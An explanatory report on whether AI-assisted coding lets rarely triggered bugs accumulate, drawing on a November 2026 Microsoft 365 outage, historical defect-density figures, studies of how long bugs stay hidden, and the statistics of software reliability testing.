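# AI-assisted coding, undetected rare bugs and the software industry's tolerance of defects

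## How a bug gets from a code change to users

A bug is a mistake in a program's code that can make it behave wrongly under some conditions. Programmers have always released software with bugs, and have relied on colleagues, tests and later repairs to keep the damage tolerable. AI systems now write a large part of the new code at some companies, and people disagree about whether these safeguards still work when nobody can read all of it. Much of the disagreement is about how a bug gets from the change that introduces it to the users it affects. An outage at Microsoft in November 2026 is a well-documented example.

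### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers of Microsoft 365, its suite of online office services, to fix an earlier problem. Connections to Exchange Online, the company's email service, and to many of its other services pass through these servers. The update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without visible trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report to customers.

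The defect caused problems when the updated servers were under heavy load. A program that does many things at once uses locks, which let one task reserve a piece of data while others wait. When too many tasks need the same lock, they spend their time waiting, which engineers call lock contention. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the defect caused lock contention inside an internal Windows process until a server ran out of processor time and memory. The contention was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores. The update had passed Microsoft's tests under simulated heavy traffic before release, but those tests ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the simulated traffic had also not matched real traffic (*Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected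 in Data Centres Since July*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Three conditions coincided on 12 November. About fifteen hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched automatically to the gateway that also carries Exchange Online, and a few servers in some regions began to fail. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, and later to planned maintenance. Traffic then peaked during the American working day. According to Microsoft's final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

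When a gateway server froze, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to a healthy server, as designed. The healthy server ran the same code, took on the extra load and froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. A separate issue let the failure spread past the divisions that should have kept it within one region. Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, told Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, that failover, the automatic switch to spare equipment, should have protected customers. In this case it spread the problem. Spare servers work well against a broken disk or a blown power supply, which usually affects one machine at a time, but offer much less protection against a defect that every spare shares.

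The impact lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November. These times come from *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the consultancy 365Fanatic's summary of the final report. Severity varied by region and by how people connected. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026), Redmond reported nearly 18 hours of trouble with his own email and called the outage one of the biggest in Microsoft 365's history. Information Age reported that millions of accounts were affected, including some at government agencies. Britain's National Health Service had no email or Teams for the day. Microsoft found no permanent loss of business email. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been idle for more than 30 days expired and bounced, according to a report quoted in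 Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), but Microsoft did not disclose how many.

### Why Microsoft could not simply undo the update

The quickest way to fix a bad update is usually to undo it, and large software companies prepare for this. Rollback returns machines to the previous version. Flighting means releasing a change to small groups first, so that engineers can stop it early. Feature flags let engineers turn off a piece of code without a new release. According to Constantin, Lamanna wrote that none of these could quickly revert a change that was several months old.

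All three work best within hours or days of a release. After a few months, engineers have usually made many other changes, and returning to the old version would undo those too. The cause is also harder to find, because when a service breaks, engineers naturally suspect the most recent changes. In this case, the most recent changes (the Teams traffic and the missing capacity) did contribute to the failure.

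Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to establish that the overload came from servers dropping out, not from an overall rise in traffic. They restarted servers, but the waiting traffic swamped each one as it came back. They then wrote a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The update in effect undid the July change, but engineers first had to find that change and then write the reversal as new code during the outage.

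Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November, which described the outage as a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft's preliminary report traced the cause to the July update two days later, and Microsoft did not say in the statement who or what wrote the update's code. The outage is good evidence of how a defect can hide and the disruption it can cause when it surfaces, but not of whether AI-written code is better or worse than human-written code.

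### Defects, failures and the checks between them

Microsoft's gateway servers contained a defect from July onwards, but it did not cause an outage until November. Engineers call the outage a *failure*, meaning that a running program behaved wrongly because something triggered a defect. Until then the defect was *latent*, meaning that it was in released code but nobody had noticed it.

How long a defect stays latent depends largely on its *trigger rate* and the code's *exposure*. The trigger rate is how often the defect causes a failure, per run, per request or per hour of use. Exposure is how much real use the code has had. The July update ran on gateway servers worldwide for over three months, so its exposure was enormous, but under ordinary load the trigger rate was so low that Microsoft observed no problem. When the load per server rose, the trigger rate rose too, and within two hours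 most of the servers were down. A long record without failures is therefore evidence about the conditions in which the code has run, but much weaker evidence about conditions it has not yet met.

A code change usually has to pass several checks before release. At most companies, a programmer edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes for others to examine before anyone merges it into the main program. Automatic checks run on the proposal. *Static analysis* inspects the code without running it, looking for suspicious patterns such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. A *test* runs the code under chosen conditions and compares the result with the expected one. In *code review*, someone or something other than the author reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. After passing these checks, the change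 goes out, often to a small share of machines first, while engineers watch for signs of trouble.

Each of these checks can miss a defect like Microsoft's. Static analysis finds the patterns it was programmed to detect. Reviewers see the text of a change, from which it is hard to tell how forty or sixty processor cores will compete for a lock at the busiest hour. Tests cover the conditions that somebody thought of and was able to set up. Gradual release catches problems that appear in ordinary use within days or weeks. Microsoft's load tests had heavy traffic but too few cores to expose the defect, and its worldwide release had enough cores but too little traffic per server until November.

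AI tools can take part at almost any point in this sequence. The simpler ones suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. A *coding agent* is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. It may also open the pull request itself. Code is *AI-assisted* here if an AI tool wrote any of it, whether or not a person then edited it. AI systems also review code and write tests, so AI can add defects at one stage and remove them at another.

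### How much code AI writes, and why it worries people

Leaders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have said publicly that Claude writes roughly 90% of the company's code.

Anthropic sells Claude and has a strong incentive to use it heavily, so its share of AI-assisted code is probably well above that of a typical bank or hospital. A large share also doesn't necessarily mean a large number of defects. If Claude wrote 90% of the code but the total amount stayed the same, reviewers could work much as before. Review becomes harder when the total grows, because people read no faster than they used to.

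Critics fear that people can no longer read all this code carefully. They expect that mistakes that show up at once will still get fixed, but that reviewers and tests will miss those that appear only under unusual conditions, and that these will accumulate in systems that millions of people depend on. When one causes a failure, there may be nobody who understands the code well enough to fix it quickly.

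Defenders of AI-assisted coding reply that software has always shipped with defects, and that companies rely on review, tests, gradual release and quick fixes to keep the harm to a level customers accept, rather than on catching every defect. They add that these safeguards apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that AI can strengthen them by writing tests and reviewing changes that no person would have had time for.

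Both critics and defenders of AI-assisted coding can cite the Microsoft outage. Critics can point out that a careful company tested its update, released it gradually, watched it for months and still missed the defect. Defenders can answer that the service was back within about a day and that this sort of defect can arise without AI. These points don't settle much, because the dispute is mainly about how many changes are made, how good they are, and how many defects get past the checks.

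### Counting the defects that get through

A simple piece of accounting puts those quantities together. The *escape rate* of a check is the share of defects that it fails to catch. If a reviewer finds six defects in every ten, the escape rate of review is 0.4. Then, over any period:

latent defects added = number of changes × defects per change × escape rate of each check in turn

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 100 changes a month, with an average of 0.2 defects in each. After adopting an AI tool, it makes 200 changes a month, with an average of 0.15 defects in each. The same reviewers now have twice as much to read and are assumed to miss 70% of the defects instead of 50%. The tests stay the same.

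| | Before the AI tool | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 200 |
| Defects per change | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Defects written | 20 | 30 |
| Escape rate of review | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Defects left after review | 10 | 21 |
| Escape rate of tests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Latent defects added | 4 | 8.4 |

The team's code has fewer defects per change than before, but the team releases more than twice as many latent defects. Tired reviewers explain only part of this increase. If review had stayed as effective as before, 6 defects would have escaped, up from 4, because there are twice as many changes. To get back to 4 with the weaker review, the team would need tests that let through about 19% of the defects reaching them instead of 40%. Or it could keep its tests and reduce the AI tool's defects to about 0.07 per change, less than half the assumed figure.

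The same arithmetic holds for larger increases. If an engineer with AI tools contributes ten times as much code as before, the product of defects per line and the escape rate must fall to one tenth of its old level to keep the engineer from adding more latent defects than before. This comparison is crude, since some of the extra code may be tests or short-lived experiments in which a defect hurts nobody. But it shows that even if AI makes fewer mistakes than a person, that alone would not answer the critics.

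Each escape rate in the formula has to refer to the defects that reach that check, which are not a random sample. A defect that got past a reviewer because it appears only under unusual conditions is more likely than most to get past the tests as well. If the tests in the example's first month miss 40% of defects in general but 60% of the ones that reviewers overlook, 6 defects escape instead of 4. Measuring each check separately and multiplying the results therefore tends to underestimate how many defects escape.

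The number of changes should include repairs. Microsoft's July update was a repair, and it introduced the defect that took the service down. The formula also counts only the defects being added. Latent defects leave a program when users run into them and engineers fix them, or when someone deletes the code that contains them, so a team that adds defects faster can keep the total steady if it also finds and repairs them faster.

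The formula's main weakness is that it counts every defect as one, whether the defect misaligns a button once a year or freezes four fifths of a company's gateway servers. The expected harm from a defect depends on its trigger rate, its exposure, and how much damage each failure does, including any further failures it sets off. A team that lets 8 trivial defects through in a month may do its users less harm than a team that lets through 4, if one of the 4 is in a server that everybody's email has to pass through.

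## How many bugs software had before AI, and how long they stayed hidden

Any claim that AI tools make software buggier needs a figure for how buggy it was before. The usual measure is *defect density*, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. Published densities for finished software range from 0.04 to 50. Some of that spread is real, but much of it comes from people counting different things at different stages. A few of the most quoted numbers are also hard to trace to any data.

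### Estimates for commercial software

Many people take their figure for bugs per line of code from *Code Complete*, a programming handbook by Steve McConnell. The 2004 edition gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code, according to yegor256's slides *Defects Density*. *Bugs per lines of code*, a software tester's 2007 blog post, cites the same book for a range of 15 to 50, apparently from the first edition of 1993. McConnell compiled these ranges from other authors' summaries. The average also leaves out the worst projects. McConnell warned that projects with ten times as many errors tend not to report them and probably never get finished.

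The book also reports that Microsoft's software had 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in released products. The older quotation credits these figures to "Moore 1992". People still cite them for modern commercial software, but they describe Microsoft before Windows 95. The 2004 edition repeated them unchanged. If both numbers are right, Microsoft's testing removed at least 95% of the defects that anyone ever found.

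In *Software Quality Metrics* (2021), Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects for decades, called lines of code one of three "very hazardous" measures, because counting lines ignores fixed costs and so distorts the economics of quality. Jones preferred *function points*, which measure a program's size by what it does for its users. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones put the American average around 2012 at 5 defects per function point, of which only 1.75 were in the code. The rest were in requirements, designs, documents and faulty repairs.

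Comparing Jones's figure with McConnell's range requires knowing how many lines of code make up a function point, which depends on the programming language. At 100 lines per function point, Jones's 1.75 becomes 17.5 code defects per thousand lines, and at 50 lines it becomes 35. Jones was estimating the defects that people make, before any testing or review, so his figure should be compared with Microsoft's 10 to 20 rather than its 0.5.

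Nobody outside Jones's firm can check these averages. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, pointed out that a 2002 presentation by Jones gave averages for "defect potentials" without explaining where they came from. It also compared a November 2010 slide, which listed about 675 companies and 13,500 projects, with a similar slide from 21 months earlier and found changes that were hard to interpret. Confidentiality may explain some of this. Crocker (2020) wrote in *Request for links to papers about software defect densities* that figures for closed-source code are very hard to get. Crocker had published defect rates for about four million lines of C++ and was not free to name the source either.

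### Scans of open-source code

Coverity, which sells static-analysis tools, measured defect density by running its tool over a project and dividing the number of defects the tool reported by the number of lines, excluding comments and blank lines. An early edition of its *Scan Report on Open Source Software* gives this definition. Coverity's first scan covered 17.5 million lines in 32 open-source projects and found an average of 0.434 defects per thousand lines, according to a passage quoted in *Defect Density* (2019).

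By 2012 the open-source average was 0.69, about double the 2008 figure. The Ganssle Group's *Coverity Scan 2012* attributes the rise to Coverity adding more checkers, which let the tool find more kinds of defect. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the code got worse.

Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) gives a rate of 0.59 defects per thousand lines of code for open-source C and C++ projects in 2013. TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects* gives an average of 0.72 for 493 proprietary projects that companies had submitted, totalling 684 million lines. Coverity considered a rate of 1.0 or lower good.

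Those averages are low partly because developers on the open-source projects used Coverity's reports to find and fix defects, almost 50,000 of them in 2013 alone. A project that fixes everything the tool flags gets a density of zero, however many other bugs it has. The proprietary code came from owners who had chosen to have it scanned, and they were probably more careful than average. Coverity also had a commercial interest in publicising the results. The scans are good evidence that large projects contained hundreds or thousands of defects that a tool could find, but they don't provide an estimate of the total number of bugs.

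### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flight software has a reputation as the least buggy large program ever written. It had about 420,000 lines of code and a support staff of about 275, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Engineers recorded every fault, including those they caught by reading designs and code before building the program. They fixed each one, looked for its root cause, corrected the step in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the code for similar mistakes.

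An earlier review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), put the cost of developing and checking the software at about $100 million a year. That is roughly $240 a year for each line of flight code, although the money also paid for other software, such as simulators and test tools. The reviewers called the software and the procedures "in the main, excellent".

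Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2025) give the usually quoted figure for the Shuttle software at release as 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with the 2.0 most often cited for software in general. A 1996 magazine article called the Shuttle software bug-free. Nancy Leveson, who had chaired the 1993 review, wrote in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) that such claims are untrue, though the achievement was remarkable. Leveson counted 16 errors of the most severe class in the first ten years, according to *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* (2014), a blog post by someone who had worked on NASA software. Eight of these stayed in the flight code, and operators avoided the commands that might trigger them. Twelve less severe errors also appeared during flights.

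Engineers recorded 2,764 errors in successive versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software before the first flight, in April 1981, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). James Orr, who helped to verify the software, estimated that about 55 of these errors could have killed the crew. In January 1986, after almost five years of flights, the software still contained more than 300 errors that people would find over the next 25 years.

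Dividing by 420,000 lines gives about 6.6 errors per thousand lines before the first flight and 0.7 still undetected in January 1986. Both figures are rough because the program's size changed over time. The second is seven times the famous 0.1, but both may be correct if the 0.1 covers only errors found fairly soon after a release. The 0.7 is a rare measurement of the defects latent on a particular date, and obtaining it took a quarter of a century of well-funded searching.

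At least one developer reported a lower defect density than the Shuttle's. Rogers (2002), in *Ada success story in IEEE Software*, relayed an engineer's figure of 0.04 defects per thousand lines, or four in 100,000. Finding one more defect would raise that density by a quarter.

### Why the densities can't be compared

| Defects per 1,000 lines | What was in the count | Who counted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
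| 10–20 | Defects in Microsoft's code | Microsoft's testers | Before release, about 1992 |
| 0.5 | Defects in Microsoft's products | Unclear | After release, about 1992 |
| 1–25 | Errors in delivered software generally | Many authors, compiled by McConnell | After delivery |
| 0.59 | Defects that one tool could detect | Coverity | 2013, after years of fixes |
| 6.6 | Errors in Shuttle flight software | NASA's contractors | Before the first flight |
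| 0.7 | Errors left in Shuttle flight software | NASA and its contractors | Found from 1986 to 2011 |

The table's figures for the Shuttle in 1986 and an ordinary open-source project in 2013 are not directly comparable. The Shuttle looks slightly buggier, but its engineers counted everything that anybody found in 25 years, whereas Coverity counted only what one program could detect on one occasion.

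Defect rates are also hard to compare because teams define lines and defects differently. One line of Python can do the work of several lines of C, and some teams count comments as lines. Some record a misspelt message as a defect, while others record only crashes. Horner and Symons put the average at 10 to 20 errors per thousand lines, and wrote that about 10 per thousand remain even in software tested as thoroughly as is practical. That is twenty times the figure for Microsoft's released products, so the two figures probably refer to different kinds of error.

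The number of known defects also depends on how much people use the code. Popular functions collect more reports, as The Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) explains, and researchers can rarely find out how much use a program gets. Defect density is also a poor predictor of how often a program will fail. For safety-critical systems, engineers more often measure the time between failures, according to InformIT. In airliners, certain catastrophic failures must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

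A defect density for AI-assisted code therefore means little when compared with McConnell's average or Coverity's. A fair comparison would need similar programs, the same way of counting defects, and about the same amount of use since release.

### How long bugs stay hidden

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 cases, from 35 popular open-source projects, in which one pull request introduced a defect and a later one repaired it. In one case, a contributor to Pytest, a testing tool for Python, changed how the tool recognises a *virtual environment*, a folder that keeps one project's packages separate from another's. The new method looked for a standard marker file. The change passed tests and review, but environments made with conda, a package manager, didn't have that file, so Pytest began running test files that belonged to installed packages.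 Users reported the problem after 23 days, and a fix followed two days later.

Across the 212 cases, the median time from the faulty change to the repair was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215, or over three years. Bugs in general probably last longer, because Patel and colleagues only included cases where the pull requests for the faulty change and the repair both dated from 2021 to 2026. The sample therefore could not include a bug that lasted ten years or one that nobody had found yet. In 129 cases the program gave a wrong result without an error message, which may help explain why users took months to notice.

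In January 2026 the researcher Jenny Guanni Qu traced about 125,000 fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to the changes that had introduced the bugs. The bugs had lasted about two years on average, and a few had lasted more than twenty. Security bugs seem to last longer. Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, calculated in 2016 that the kernel's known vulnerabilities had been there for about five years on average before someone fixed them. In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average of more than four years across several large open-source projects, with project averages ranging from about two years in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic.

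The difference arises because most bugs cause trouble for users, who then complain. A security bug often does nothing until someone sends the program input that no honest user would send, so in ordinary use it can go almost untriggered for years. An attacker who finds it can trigger it at will.

Heartbleed was a bug in code added to OpenSSL to let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and asked for the same message back. The request included a stated length for the message, but the code did not compare this with the real length. An attacker could send one byte, say that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys.

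A second OpenSSL developer reviewed the code before it was added on 31 December 2011, and the project released it in March 2012. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and it became public on 7 April 2014, more than two years after the review. By one estimate, about half a million websites were vulnerable. The code was very widely used in that time, but ordinary browsers never sent a false length, so normal traffic would not have revealed the bug. Coverity, whose tool had scanned a great deal of open-source code by then, called Heartbleed a difficult case, TechCentral.ie reported.

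Even carefully engineered software can hide bugs for years. Orr describes a Shuttle defect that flew on at least 24 missions before testers found it in March 1986. It could have cut off fuel to the steering jets only if a certain kind of emergency began within 1.5 seconds of a particular fuel operation, but switching to the backup computer would not then have helped. *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* describes another Shuttle error, introduced in 1989, that disrupted communications on *Endeavour* about two decades later, a few minutes after the shuttle reached orbit.

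### What ordinary maintenance looks like

Most bugs are far less dramatic than these. Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python, has a public tracker where anyone can report problems. People opened 4,225 tickets there between August 2021 and August 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. Django's volunteers classified 1,988 of them (47%) as bugs and marked 947 of those as fixed, about one every two days. Trackers like this also collect duplicates and mistaken reports, so not all of the other 1,041 are neglected bugs.

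A typical fixed bug involved four people and five comments, and the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days. About a fifth of the fixed bugs took longer than a month. The median for these was 121 days, during which people were using released versions with the defect.

Five days is short compared with the 88 days in Patel and colleagues' sample, which are counted from the faulty change rather than from the report. The two figures come from different sets of bugs, but they suggest that bugs usually go unreported for most of the time they exist. Defenders of AI-assisted coding are right that well-run projects are good at repairing bugs quickly, but quick repair doesn't help with bugs that nobody has noticed.

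Django had been public for 16 years when this period began, and users were still finding bugs at a steady rate. AI coding tools spread during the same five years, so the figures don't reflect only software from before AI, but they give a fair picture of the defects that developers and users of a respected project tolerated.

### The old bugs that AI systems found

All of these counts include only the bugs that people or the tools of the time found. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began searching this old code and found bugs that people and earlier tools had missed.

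OpenSSL is a good test of how long bugs can stay hidden, because security researchers had reviewed it repeatedly since Heartbleed. In January 2026 the project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the security company AISLE with its AI system. Some had been in the code since the late 1990s. The maintainers rated only one as high severity and most of the others as low.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, a related system, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a popular video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg about five million times without exposing the bug. Anthropic said the model had found thousands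 of serious vulnerabilities, but that total is less certain than the individual cases. Experts hired by the company had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but developers had so far patched fewer than 1% of the bugs.

gyptazy's *Programming After AI*, a blog post from around May 2026, describes what this was like for people who run servers. Flaws in the Linux kernel and in QEMU, which runs virtual machines, came out one after another within weeks, and at least one of the fixes was incomplete, so that a second attack soon followed. The post gives no counts, but it makes the reasonable point that the surge of reports did not mean that software had suddenly become worse.

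How much safer all these repairs make software depends on whether bugs are sparse or dense, which Aitel and Geer (2025) put first in their list of unknowns in *AI and Secure Code Generation*. Fixing one serious bug makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but changes almost nothing if it has 6,000. Twelve new vulnerabilities in a library as heavily audited as OpenSSL suggest that bugs are denser than many people assumed, at least in old C code that handles untrusted data. Repeated searches of the same code with equally capable systems would provide better evidence. If each search found fewer bugs than the one before, the supply would be running out.

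The discoveries count against the belief that human review had found nearly all the serious bugs in important software. They count less against the more modest claim that the remaining bugs did tolerable harm. The OpenBSD bug was there for 27 years, and no one is known to have exploited it. Aitel and Geer distinguish between a hazard, such as a flaw that lets a program overwrite its own memory, and a risk, which exists only if an attacker can reach the flaw and exploit it. They mention that a bug OpenAI found in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, turned out not to be exploitable.

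Old bugs did little harm partly because finding them took rare skill and a lot of time. AI systems have made the search much easier for attackers as well as maintainers. A bug that was harmless in practice for 27 years can therefore become dangerous even if the program hasn't changed.

The new searches also make it harder to compare code written before and after AI tools arrived, because the old defect densities came from weaker detection methods. If a company now checks its AI-assisted code with a strong AI system and finds twice as many defects per thousand lines as it recorded in 2019, the code may be worse, or the system may be finding more of the defects, as in 2012, when a better tool doubled Coverity's count. Running the same system on the 2019 code would help show which, though users would already have found some of the bugs in it.

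## Why rarely triggered bugs escape testing and measurement

The bugs users find first are mostly the ones that come up often, so they are not a random sample of the bugs in a program. Within a single product, one defect may cause failures thousands of times as often as another. Tests and bug counts pick up the frequent defects and miss most of the rest.

### How widely trigger rates vary

The best-known data come from an analysis that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. It covered problems that customers had reported over several years with nine of the company's most widely used software products. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes before they had problems. That depends on how many failures each defect would otherwise cause, so he used a statistical model to estimate how trigger rates varied across defects. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under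 Statistical Quality-Control*, summarised the results in eight classes.

| Average time between failures for one user | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

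A third of the defects in IBM's products would each cause a failure for a given user about once in 5,000 years of use. IBM could learn of them only because many customers ran the same products. Across 10,000 installations, such a defect causes about two failures a year.

In a product with 1,000 defects in these proportions, one user would run into about 8.4 failures a year. Fixing the 14 most frequent defects would cut that to 3.9, while fixing the 616 rarest would cut it only to 8.2. Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a small number of high-rate defects, which turn up early in a product's life. For most defects found later, Adams thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix, because installing it takes work and can introduce new defects.

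In each of the nine products, the rarest class held between 31% and 34% of the defects. But the figures describe mainframe software from more than forty years ago, and they are estimates from a model, because nobody can observe 5,000 years of use on one machine. They also include only defects that somebody found, so the true share of very rare ones was probably higher. Few people seem to have repeated the analysis. In an email to a mailing list, Martyn (2021) called Adams's paper the only analysis of the question he had ever seen.

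Some recent measurements of AI-written code show a similar spread on a much smaller scale. Researchers had coding agents write dozens of versions of a roughly 500-line program and ran each one on a million random inputs. According to The Shape of Code, which reanalysed the data, one version gave 421 wrong outputs, another 1,222 and another 10,052. In an older experiment with the same specification, one mistake caused around 80% of the wrong outputs and another caused 16%. Once programmers had fixed those two, other mistakes began to show.

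### What a clean set of tests can tell you

Suppose a defect causes one request in a million to fail, and a team tests 10,000 randomly chosen requests. The team has about a 1% chance of seeing the defect. It would need about 700,000 tests for an even chance, and 3 million for a 95% chance. In general, if the trigger rate is p and the team runs n independent tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) for small p.

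After release, the chance of noticing this defect depends on how often the program runs. A service that handles a billion requests a day will hit it about 1,000 times daily, and its engineers will probably notice within hours. A program that runs 1,000 times a day will hit it about once in 2.7 years. By then the people who wrote the code may have moved on, and a single odd result may not seem worth investigating.

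By contrast, the AI-written program with 421 wrong outputs in a million would be easy to catch. Ten thousand random tests would expose it about 98% of the time, though a hundred would do so only about 4% of the time.

The same formula also works backwards, from a clean set of tests to a limit on the trigger rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

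(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very accurate when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

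If 10,000 tests run without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 requests, according to the rule of three, which gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would have 300,000 failures daily.

Most test suites don't justify even this limit, because their tests are not a random sample. Programmers usually write each test for a particular case. Rerunning the same 10,000 tests every night doesn't raise n if the code always gives the same output for the same input. If a test fails and an engineer repairs the code, the count strictly speaking restarts from zero, because the repair may have broken something else.

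### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates

For some uses, one failure in a million is far too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system whose probability of failure must not exceed one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, a typical target in aviation. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is too few for a reliable estimate, so a real test would have to run even longer.

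Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one-in-eleven chance of surviving another 10,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of surviving another billion.

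Engineers have some opinion of a program before they test it, because they know who built it, how carefully, and how well similar programs have worked. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this, but showed that confidence in very high reliability would then rest almost entirely on that opinion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours will end up expecting a million hours without failure only if they more or less expected that from the start. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone's record with a development method justified so strong a belief.

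Engineers also hoped to extrapolate from progress by testing a program, fixing each bug as it appeared, and fitting a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from one program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. This is because, as Adams's data suggest, the frequent bugs turn up first, and each later one takes longer to find and matters less. When Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, was tested, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

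These results are limited by the assumption that testing runs about as fast as real use, which is true of a flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second. But if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test of about 16 months, which is long but possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

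Computers have also become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now simulate far more testing than in the 1990s. But they thought the difficulty had moved to trusting the simulator and the *oracle*, the method for deciding whether each output is right. Nobody can check three million outputs by hand. If the oracle misjudges one input in a million, the tests cannot show that the program fails less often than that.

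Most software doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. An online shop that loses one order in a million can apologise and send a refund, and running three million automated tests is practical if there is a good way to check the answers. The impossibility results matter for programs in which a single failure may kill people or cause irreversible damage. They apply equally to code written by humans and by AI, so a long run without serious failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, whether an AI company or an aircraft maker reports it.

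### Tests have to resemble real use

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. A program's *operational profile* is the mix of operations it performs, with the probability of each. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) defines reliability as the probability of running without failure for a given time in a given environment, so a program's reliability can differ from one environment to another. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a figure measured at the first to predict reliability at the second.

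If an operation makes up one in 10,000 of the tests but one in 100 of the real requests, a defect in it will cause failures a hundred times as often in use as in testing. In the worst case, the tests never include the condition that triggers the bug. No number of tests with other dates will reveal a bug that appears only on 29 February, and Microsoft's load tests, which ran mostly on machines with too few cores, could have gone on much longer without exposing the July defect.

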